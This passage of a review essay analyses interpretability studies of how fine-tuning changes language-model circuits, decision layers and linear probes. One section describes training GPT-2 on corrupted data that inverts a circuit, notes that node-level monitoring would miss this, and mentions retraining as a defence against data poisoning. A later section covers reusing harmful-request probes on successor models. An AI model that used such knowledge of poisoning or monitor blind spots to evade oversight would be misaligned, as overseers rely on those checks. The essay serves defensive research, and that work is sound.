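More recent experiments on other models suggest that the answer depends on what the fine-tuning teaches. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They then had each original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's stored representations of the prompt. Habits such as answering in German or refusing requests mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting data into a structured format mostly did not. This suggests that those skills depend on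 changes in what the model computes while writing its answer.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, asked whether the later layers of a fine-tuned model still have their effect when they receive the base model's earlier state. He ran all four combinations of early and late layers from the two models and measured how far the late layers shifted the margin towards the fine-tuned model's preferred token:

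> dependence = shift after the fine-tuned model's early layers − shift after the base model's early layers

In OpenMath2, a mathematics model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers shifted the margin by 3.28 when they followed the model's own early layers and by 3.43 when they followed the base model's, so they worked just as well without the fine-tuned early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average shift was 2.44 with the tuned model's earlier layers but only 0.76 with the base model's, so about two thirds of the effect depended on changes to the earlier layers.

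Zhou's study is another single-author preprint, and it measured single tokens at points where the two models disagreed. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in the PowerShell comparison, is among those whose late layers depended strongly on their own early layers. In such a model, a layer 12 head could remain in the circuit but work differently because the layers that feed it have changed.

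## Arithmetic and damaged training: components stay while connections change

The entity-tracking study did not show what happens to a circuit when fine-tuning teaches a model something it does badly. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case by training three base models, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, on mathematical problems. They extracted a circuit at each checkpoint and found that the connections between components changed much more than the components themselves.

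### Five tasks with room to improve

Most of the results come from Pythia-1.4B, which the researchers fine-tuned separately on each task. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 32 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices).

| Task | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 47% | 97% |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | the same, with larger numbers | 10% | 70% |
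| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 40% | 96% |
| Sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 16% | 93% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 19% | 93% |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201, for x = 4 | 32% | 99% |

Training used 80 percent of the problems, and the other 20 percent were used to measure accuracy and find circuits. GPT-Neo and OPT appear only in a comparison on addition and subtraction.

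### Scoring every connection at once

The researchers scored the connections with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses gradients to avoid patching each one. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as 12 + 7 and 12 − 7. If e is the signal that a connection carries, its score is

> score = | (e(corrupted) − e(clean)) · (1/m) Σ g(k) |, summed over k = 1 to m

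Here g(k) is the gradient of the loss with respect to that signal, taken at the k-th of m steps between the two prompts. The score is the change in the signal multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it, averaged over the m steps.

The average matters because the output may not respond at one end of the path. Suppose a signal changes by 2 and the gradients at five steps are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.3, so the score is 0.6. Using only the gradient at the first step would give a score of 0 and miss the connection.

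Wang, Hu and colleagues used five steps and kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of connections. In most tasks the resulting circuit was more than 80 percent faithful at every checkpoint, including the one before training. The main exception was addition and subtraction, where the circuit was 77.5 percent faithful before training.

A circuit can be faithful in a model that gets most of the problems wrong, because faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model, not with the right answers. A faithful circuit may therefore reproduce the model's mistakes too. Before training, the circuit may consist largely of components that read a sum and produce a plausible number.

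The researchers also checked that these early circuits were more than noise. They altered between 10 and 90 percent of the problems, extracted the circuit again, and compared its connections with the original ones. The pretrained model's circuits were much more stable than those of a model with random weights.

### Node and edge overlap

Circuit studies often call components nodes and connections edges. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard similarity:

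> Jaccard similarity = items in both circuits / items in at least one

Take an invented circuit with four heads, A, B, C and D, before and after training:

| | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C, D | A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D |
| After | A, B, C, D, E | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E |

Four of the five nodes are in both circuits, so the node similarity is 0.8. The circuits share only two of six distinct edges, A→B and C→D, so the edge similarity is 0.33. Someone who compared only the heads would conclude that the circuit had barely changed.

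To track training, Wang, Hu and colleagues used a different measure, the change rate. For each step from one checkpoint to the next, they divided the number of nodes or edges that changed by the number in the initial circuit, then averaged the results over all the steps. In the example, nodes change by 25 percent because one joins, and edges change by 100 percent because two leave and two others join.

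The change rate can exaggerate the lasting effect of training. If a connection drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next, it counts as two changes, although the final circuit is the same as the first.

### Why edges change more than nodes

Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes in the three tasks the researchers highlight (addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples). Edges also changed more than nodes in the other tasks, in all three models, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest change rates. In every case, the changes shrank as training continued.

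In Pythia, new nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while edges appeared and disappeared mainly in the middle layers. The early layers changed little.

Edges change more than components partly because of how the method defines a circuit. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP block, for 408 components in all. About 80,000 edges are possible between components in different layers, so a 5 percent circuit has at least 4,000 edges, or about ten per component. A component leaves the circuit only when it loses its last edge, so it can lose most of its edges and still count as unchanged.

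Edges can vary more than nodes even when the model isn't trained further. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared circuits for different wordings of the name task in an unchanged GPT-2 small. When they added a sentence that repeats the second name, the new circuit had all the same nodes but an edge overlap of 92 percent. With two added sentences, the edge overlap was 85 percent. The differences came from extra edges leading from the added names.

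A ratio of two or three is therefore weak evidence that training acts mainly on connections. Better evidence would come from comparing the change during training with the difference between two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint using different problems.

To test where the changes occur, the researchers picked the five layers in which the most edges had changed and trained the model again, giving those layers larger LoRA matrices (rank 32) than the others (rank 8). This did better than giving the larger matrices to five random layers, by an average of 4 percentage points across the five tasks. The gain was 10.5 points on sequences but only 0.5 on multiplication and division.

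This suggests that training helps most in the layers with the most rewiring. But the researchers also set separate learning rates for the chosen layers and do not say whether the random layers had the same rates.

### The contrast with entity tracking

Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast their result with the entity-tracking study, where fine-tuning seemed mainly to add heads to an existing circuit. They attribute the difference to how well the model did the task before fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning only strengthens the existing mechanism if the model already does the task well, but builds a new circuit out of existing parts if the model does it badly.

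The two results can be reconciled because both studies found that most of the original components stayed in the circuit, and the entity-tracking test could not detect a change in the connections.

Goat also learned arithmetic, but Prakash and colleagues examined its circuit for entity tracking, which the training did not target. Wang, Hu and colleagues examined the circuit for the task they were training. We would expect the trained task's circuit to change more, however well the model did that task at the start.

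Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B already tracked entities correctly 66 percent of the time and Pythia solved 47 percent of the easiest sums, so the starting points don't divide neatly into good and bad. Using EAP-IG to extract both the arithmetic and entity-tracking circuits from Llama-7B and Goat would help separate the effect of starting skill from that of the training target.

### A circuit damaged and re-formed

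Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small directly on the name task, which it already did well. They then trained it on corrupted versions of the task to see how this affected the circuit.

On correct sentences, training made the existing circuit stronger. The model's average margin between the right and the wrong name was 3.55 before training, 6.32 after one pass through the data (an epoch) and 26.83 after 100. The researchers found a new circuit at each stage and also ran the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model:

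| Epochs | Margin of the new circuit | Margin of the original circuit | Original as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 81% |
| 3 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 81% |
| 10 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 90% |
| 100 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 98% |

The third column assumes the added heads raise the margin, because Chhabra and colleagues publish only the size of the difference. On that assumption, the original heads account for most of the improvement. Some heads also changed roles. L10H10, formerly a backup name mover, became a regular one, and its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs.

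The researchers then damaged the model in two ways. In one dataset, they replaced the correct final name with a random name from outside the sentence. After three epochs, the model still ranked "Mary" first in a sentence where it was the right answer, but by only 0.3 logits over "Elizabeth", which did not appear in the sentence. The name movers could no longer copy the right name. The heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name now steered it away from both names.

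The other dataset ended each sentence with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. L9H9, one of the main name movers, now raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the other name's. The negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right answer, now lowered the repeated name's instead.

Measuring node overlap would miss almost all of this damage, because the same heads still matter but some now do the opposite of what they did before. A monitoring tool that checks only whether L9H9 is active could therefore give the wrong reading in the damaged model.

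When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the damaged models on correct sentences, the original circuit re-formed within a few epochs and became stronger than before. They suggest retraining on clean data as a possible defence against data poisoning. They found the same sequence of strengthening, damage and recovery in a second GPT-2 circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year.

The recovery does not prove that the damaged model had kept the old mechanism in a hidden form. Training on the clean data also strengthens the circuit in an undamaged model, so it may have rebuilt the circuit in the damaged one. A comparison with a model that had never learned the task, like the one Jain and colleagues included in their experiments with small models, would help distinguish these explanations.

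Tigges and colleagues found that heads can also swap roles during pretraining, which is much longer than fine-tuning, while the algorithm stays the same. In Pythia-160m, for example, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The arithmetic study fine-tuned its models on at most 16,000 short examples, counting repeats, so most components may have survived partly because the models received so little training.

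### Four variants of one Gemma model

Small overall changes can hide larger ones in the activations too. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four variants of Gemma 3 1B IT, a 26-layer Google chat model, each on one task. Chopra compared each variant with its parent but not with its siblings.

He measured the cosine similarity between the parent's and the variant's activations on the same text, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. He then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder with up to 262,144 candidate features, trained on the parent, and compared the results.

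| Training task | Examples | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw activations look almost unchanged, but the features differ substantially, especially in the later layer. Chopra concludes that stable activations can mask a large change in meaning.

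Both numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 percent of that length. The autoencoder switches a feature off completely when its value falls below a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can look like a large change in the features. It may also describe a fine-tuned model less well than the parent it was trained on. Chopra did not test whether the altered features affect the variants' answers, so his results concern representations and not circuits.

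He also reports that safety training is unusual in disrupting the early layers most, with 30 altered features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. For each direction of change that stood out, he kept the ten features that switched on or off most often, so these counts mean only that three directions stood out in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By his similarity scores, however, the safety variant changed more in layer 22, like the other three.

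### Circuits that overlap between unrelated tasks

The components that a parent's circuit shares with its descendant's may be general ones that the model uses for almost everything, even though high overlap has so far counted as evidence that the descendant kept the mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this possibility in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

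They used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They used EAP-IG to pick the top 10 percent of heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components picked in at least half of its examples.

The circuits were consistent within a task. In the median case, 88.6 percent of the components picked for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. Removing a circuit lowered accuracy far more, on average, than removing a random set of components of the same size and make-up.

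To find out whether a circuit was specific to its task, Li and Subramani removed the circuits of the other tasks as well:

> specificity gap = accuracy lost on task A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

Removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the right one, with an average gap of only 0.7 percentage points. The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Two random sets, each containing 10 percent of the components, would have a similarity of about 0.05, so even circuits for unrelated tasks can look closely related when compared with chance.

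Circuits made of individual neurons in the MLP blocks were more specific than circuits made of whole components, but they varied more from example to example. The neurons' specificity gap was 29.4 points, but in the median case only 3.9 percent of the neurons picked for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

The search method also had a large effect. With relevance patching, another gradient-based method, the specificity gap for whole components was 5.4 points. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23, less than the similarity between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

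The objection applies less strongly to circuits that contain only attention heads, such as those in the PowerShell and entity-tracking studies. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, where the circuits were almost entirely MLP blocks, tasks overlapped much more than in Llama or Qwen. But tasks can also share many heads. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that the name task and a task about coloured objects had 78 percent of their heads in common in GPT-2 Medium.

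Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, the models lost 95 percent of their accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. Arithmetic may therefore be better suited than most tasks to studying inheritance, if researchers look at the part of the circuit specific to arithmetic.

### The baseline an inheritance claim needs

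A random circuit is too easy a baseline for showing that a descendant inherited a circuit for a particular task. The parent's circuit for that task must overlap more with the descendant's circuit for the same task than with the descendant's circuits for other tasks.

They also need a ceiling, because two searches of the same model rarely find identical circuits. They can measure it by extracting the parent's circuit twice from separate sets of prompts. The retained share is then

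> retained share = (observed overlap − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a parent and its descendant have an overlap of 0.70 on one task. An unrelated task would give an overlap of 0.56 (the floor), and an unchanged model would give 0.85 (the ceiling, a number invented for this example). The retained share is then 0.14 / 0.29, or 48 percent, so the overlap is only about halfway from the floor to the ceiling.

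A suitable baseline for the PowerShell heads would be to search the same two models for the heads used for an unrelated two-way decision, such as whether a film review is positive. If L0H11 and the same layer 12 heads appeared again, we would learn little about malware detection in particular from the match between the models.

For arithmetic, Wang, Hu and colleagues report part of the baseline needed to judge how many connections persist through training. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections for addition and subtraction, 357 are also among the top 1,000 for multiplication and division, and 286 are among the top 1,000 for sequences. If about 350 of the original 1,000 were still at the top after training on addition, the overlap would be no greater than the overlap between these two kinds of arithmetic.

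## Multiple-choice answers: whether fine-tuning moves the decision layer

A descendant may keep its parent's components and still have its answer settle at a different layer. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for testing this because the answer is a single letter, so researchers can follow the candidate letters through the layers with the logit lens. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) does this in four models and concludes that each model's answer settles at a fixed layer, which fine-tuning does not move.

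Their results support the narrower claim that a short round of LoRA training rarely changes the layer at which the chosen letter becomes visible. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned descendants suggest that heavier training does delay the point at which a model's output settles.

### Defining the Hard Decision Layer

At each layer, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank the four letters by their lens logits, with rank 1 for the leading letter. They then follow the letter that the model finally outputs, whether or not it is correct, and average its rank over all the questions. If R(k) is this average after layer k, the Hard Decision Layer is the layer where R falls most steeply:

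> Hard Decision Layer = the k for which R(k − 1) − R(k) is largest

The equation in their paper reverses the subtraction, which would pick the layer where support for the final choice falls the most, but their wording and results match the version above.

Ranking the letters at random would give an average of 2.5. Here are two invented models with six layers each:

| After layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
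|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R in model A | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| R in model B | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.45 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In model A, the steepest fall is 1.0, at layer 4. Model B improves steadily, and its steepest fall is only 0.3, at layer 3. Model B has no abrupt decision point, but it still has a Hard Decision Layer by this definition. Finding such a layer in every model therefore proves nothing by itself. The size of the fall matters, as does whether it stays at the same layer across sets of questions.

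### One layer per model, with exceptions

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (science questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). They reduced every question to four answer options. The last three columns of the table are for CommonsenseQA.

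| Model | Layers | Hard Decision Layer | Average rank, layer before → at | Mean lens accuracy before | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 | 25 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | 40 | 32 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32 | 20 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% | 76% |

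In Qwen, Llama and Granite, lens accuracy before the decision layer averaged between 23 and 32 percent on every dataset, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mistral's accuracy was higher on some datasets, so part of its answer was already visible before that layer.

"Hard decision" describes Qwen well. Its final answer had an average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions, so it already ranked first on 99 of them. Llama's answers were much less settled at layer 18. The final answer's average rank there was 1.97 on MMLU-Pro, so a different letter must have ranked higher on at least 33 of the 100 questions.

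The SuperGPQA results weaken the claim that each model has one fixed decision layer. Llama's steepest fall on that dataset was 0.53, at layer 23, compared with 0.75 to 1.02 on the other datasets. The model answered 32 percent of the SuperGPQA questions correctly, so it may not have strongly favored any one answer. When several layers have similar falls, a few questions can determine which is steepest.

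The layer did not move when the researchers used three or five options on QASC, or numerals instead of letters, but the step in accuracy was less distinct with Roman numerals. With these, Qwen's lens accuracy averaged 57 percent from layer 25 onwards and reached 77 percent at the end. With letters, it averaged 70 percent and reached 72 percent. The later layers evidently contribute more when the labels are unusual.

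Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove the layers after the Hard Decision Layer, which make up as much as 44 percent of Llama's layers, and keep competitive accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. This is doubtful, because on the three datasets where Llama's Hard Decision Layer was layer 18, its average lens accuracy from that layer onwards was 14 to 17 points below its final accuracy.

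In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models stop as soon as an intermediate output was close enough to the final one, which a real system could not know in advance. Even with this advantage, Llama3-8B could skip only 0.18 percent of its layers on the MMLU benchmark, and Qwen3-8B only 0.10 percent, if accuracy was to fall by no more than 5 percent. Their criterion covers the scores of the whole vocabulary, so it is stricter than requiring a stable order among the four answer letters.

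### The fine-tuning test

To test whether training moves the decision layer, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on separate questions from each dataset. They used rank-32 LoRA for one epoch of 8,000 to 10,000 examples in batches of 64, which is only about 125 to 156 weight updates.

| Model | Dataset | Layer before → after | Final accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
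| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 18 → 18 | 80% → 86% |
| Llama | MMLU-Pro | 18 → 18 | 59% → 65% |
| Llama | QASC | 18 → 18 | 74% → 77% |
| Llama | SuperGPQA | 23 → 18 | 32% → 40% |
| Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 25 → 25 | 86% → 86% |
| Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 25 → 25 | 61% → 69% |
| Qwen | QASC | 25 → 25 | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen | SuperGPQA | 25 → 25 | 41% → 42% |

The researchers call the decision layer invariant to fine-tuning, but it moved in one case out of eight, from layer 23 to layer 18 for Llama on SuperGPQA. Fine-tuning may have produced a clearer step at layer 18, or the original figure of 23 may have been noise. Accuracy rose by an average of 5 points, but with 100 questions per dataset, most of the individual gains could be chance.

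Other parts of the model can also change while the decision layer stays the same. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's average lens accuracy from layer 18 onwards fell from 45 to 40 percent after training, while its final accuracy rose from 59 to 65 percent. On CommonsenseQA, the average fell from 63 to 60 percent and final accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent. These small differences are weak evidence that Llama's improvement appeared only in its last layers. In Qwen, average lens accuracy from layer 25 onwards rose along with final accuracy on MMLU-Pro and QASC.

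The test is therefore reasonable evidence that brief training on more questions in the same format does not move the steepest step. It cannot show whether instruction tuning moved the step, because the models the researchers call "base" were already instruction-tuned.

### When the letter appears and when the model chooses

The lens may also identify a layer other than the decision layer. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used both the lens and patching on multiple-choice questions. They patched the last token's state between two versions of each question that had the correct answer in different positions. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, the answer switched when they patched layer 24, and they traced the effect to a single attention head. The lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter later, at layers 26 and 29.

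The letter thus became visible in the lens two to five layers after the causal change. If fine-tuning moved that head's function to another layer, the letter could still become visible at layers 26 and 29, and a comparison using only the lens would not detect the move.

The model may choose an option even earlier, before it works out which letter to print. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the line break after the last option and at the words "Answer: (" that follow. In the middle layers, a probe at the line break could already identify the correct option.

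They then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in order, so that the second option might be labelled D. The probe at the line break still identified the option's position but could no longer predict its letter. The letter became readable only in the late layers, near the output. Wong and colleagues conclude that models first select an option and later bind it to a letter.

Their patching results are a reason for some caution about the first stage. When they replaced only the part of the state that the probe reads, the patch had almost no effect at the line break but a large effect at the final bracket. The early signal may therefore be a by-product, or only one of several copies of the information. If the two-stage account is right, the Hard Decision Layer is where the model binds its choice to a letter, and fine-tuning could change when the model chooses without moving that layer.

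An answer that leads at one layer can lose its lead later. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied prompts whose example labels mislead the model. The lens accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B reached about 100 percent at layers 9 to 11, then fell to 0 by layer 14. With ordinary labels, it fell to 49 percent.

### A patching study with a similar layer number

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) used patching to locate where models decide between two possible answers. The models had to complete sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" turns causation into antithesis, a contrast with the expected outcome, and reverses the right answer. Some sentences describe good behaviour and others bad, so a model cannot answer correctly just by pairing "so" with "able".

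In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, patching the state at "so" or "yet" in the early and middle layers changed the answer. Patching the last token's state had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer from around layer 15, so the evidence had apparently moved from the connective to the last token by then. Probes on individual heads could already decode the answer at the last token from about layer 11.

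Bhattacharyya and Wein infer that the higher layers only pass the decision on, and they write that swapping activations there cannot reverse it. That may be true of swapping the output of a single late attention layer, but swapping the last token's whole state can reverse the decision, because after the last layer that state alone determines the answer.

Their figure of 15 looks close to the Hard Decision Layer of 18, but the two studies differ in model version, task and method. All the models in this table have 32 layers:

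| Study | Model | Choice | Method | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Four letters | Logit lens | 18 (23 on SuperGPQA) |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | "Able" or "unable" | Patching the last token | About 15 |
| Fetterman | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Malicious or benign | Patching groups of heads | 12 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Olmo 7B Instruct | Four letters | Patching the last token | 24 |

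The papers also number layers differently. Bhattacharyya and Wein count from 0, so their layer 15 is the sixteenth, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal count from 1 in their definition. The three Llama results are in the order we would expect if evidence reaches the last token before the answer becomes visible there, but the different tasks could also produce that order. Bhattacharyya and Wein used only 30 test examples and give no layer for their second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They also tested no model before and after fine-tuning, so their study can help us interpret a decision layer but can't show whether training moves it.

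### Base models settle earlier than their instruction-tuned descendants

For the effect of heavier training, the most direct evidence comes from Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, a single-author preprint on six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The pairs include Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 3 4B. Zhou applied a lens at each layer and measured how far the predicted distribution p(k) still was from the model's own final distribution:

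> convergence gap(k) = KL(p(k) ‖ p(final))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, is 0 when the two distributions are identical. In the late layers, it was larger in the instruction-tuned models. It remained 0.43 nats larger when Zhou compared only tokens on which both models ended up about equally confident. The leading token also changed more often in the late layers of the tuned models.

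Part of the delay comes from the chat format. When Zhou ran the same text through both kinds of model, the two differed by 1.18 nats with the chat template and 0.55 nats without it.

Zhou also exchanged MLP blocks between the models in each pair. Putting the tuned model's late blocks into the base model increased the base model's gap by an average of 0.34 nats, while early and middle blocks made almost no difference. The reverse exchange reduced the tuned model's gap by 0.51. In a follow-up, the first effect shrank to 0.07 and could have been chance, but the second persisted. The late MLP blocks therefore seem to contribute to the delay, though they may not be enough to create it.

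Wei and colleagues found a delay in Qwen3-4B too, where the instruction-tuned version aligned with its final logits later than the base model did.

These results do not contradict the LoRA test. Zhou measured predictions over the whole vocabulary in general text, and the rest of the distribution can keep changing after the ranking of the four answer letters is fixed. Instruction tuning also involves much more training than 150 updates on questions in one format. Researchers could settle the question for multiple choice by measuring the Hard Decision Layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same worked examples in both prompts and patching the last token in each.

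Some evidence suggests that the mechanism comes from pretraining. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of the Olmo base model on a task that required only matching a colour to its letter. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100 percent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, long before any instruction tuning.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. These heads retrieve an answer, or an opinion about the answer, from the prompt. The base model already had this mechanism, but the ten early heads with the strongest effects after tuning had an average effect of 0.051 before tuning and 0.116 after. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates this difference. Across the early heads as a group, the fitted increase in effect was about a third.

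## Harmful requests: reusing a base model's probe on its successors

Developers can monitor a model with a linear probe that flags harmful requests. When they replace the model with a successor trained from it, they want to keep the probe because training another requires labelled prompts and new activations. Reuse works only if the successor still represents harmfulness along roughly the same direction as its parent. Fetterman's drift probe relied on a similar assumption about Llama and Foundation-Sec.

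Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested base models' probes on their successors in four model families. The probes separated unsafe from safe requests about as well in the successors as in the base models, even though the direction between the two classes had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The study is a single-author preprint, and other researchers have found that much lighter training can damage a probe.

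### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos used Llama-3.1-8B and three Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors in the study, a distilled reasoning model from DeepSeek and the developer's own chat model. Every comparison is therefore between a base model and its own successor, a kind of comparison the PowerShell study lacked.

He left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models.

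The training prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests designed to test whether a model refuses too much. The same alarming words occur in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. A probe that only detects "kill" cannot separate the two.

Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each combining one or two kinds of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts written to match them. He held out each group in turn, trained the probe on the other seven, and tested it on the held-out group, so the test prompts were always of a kind absent from the training data.

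The probe's input is the average of the residual-stream vectors at the last eight tokens. All models in a family received the same text without chat formatting. When Tsatsos moved a probe to a successor, he kept its weights and constant, along with the means and standard deviations he had used to scale the base model's activations.

He chose the layer separately for each held-out group, using only the other seven. The median choices were layers 18, 17, 40 and 43, in order of model size, but the choices varied widely, from 12 to 23 in Llama and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. The class is probably readable over a wide band of layers, so the chosen layers are weak evidence of where a decision forms.

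The result depends little on the choice of layer. With one fixed layer per family, the largest loss of AUC was 0.019. When Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer of every network, the largest loss was 0.030.

### The unchanged probe in eight successors

The rotation in the table is the angle between the parent's and the successor's safety directions. A model's safety direction is its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. The AUCs are for XSTest.

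| Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
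| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the probe to the successor models changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos also tested it on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The OR-Bench benchmark supplied 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, and the Alpaca dataset supplied 500 ordinary instructions. On the OR-Bench prompts, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

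Some of these gains occur because the successors' classes are easier to separate. The gap between the transferred probe and one trained on the successor is a fairer measure of the effect of reuse. On XSTest, the transferred probe was worse in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, the gap ranged from a loss of 0.060, in the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, to a gain of 0.028.

Tsatsos claims only that the accuracy is similar. For the distilled models, the error margins on XSTest allow losses of up to 0.045. These margins are too narrow because any two rotations share six of their seven training groups.

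### Why a rotated direction can still separate the classes

A turn of 35 degrees is small compared with the angle between two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, which is almost always close to 90 degrees. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these directions by similar amounts, so it did not single out the safety direction. In every family, it turned the direction for prompt length further than the safety direction.

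The angle also depends on how the researcher scales the activations. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without that step, a few coordinates with very large values dominate the calculation. The average cosine for the distilled 32B model then rises from 0.861 to 0.976, and the corresponding angle falls from about 31 degrees to 13.

To see what a rotation costs, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d widths apart. Then

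> AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the successor's class difference has the same length as before but has turned by an angle θ away from the direction the probe reads, the probe picks up only the part that still lies along its own direction:

> separation kept = d × cos θ

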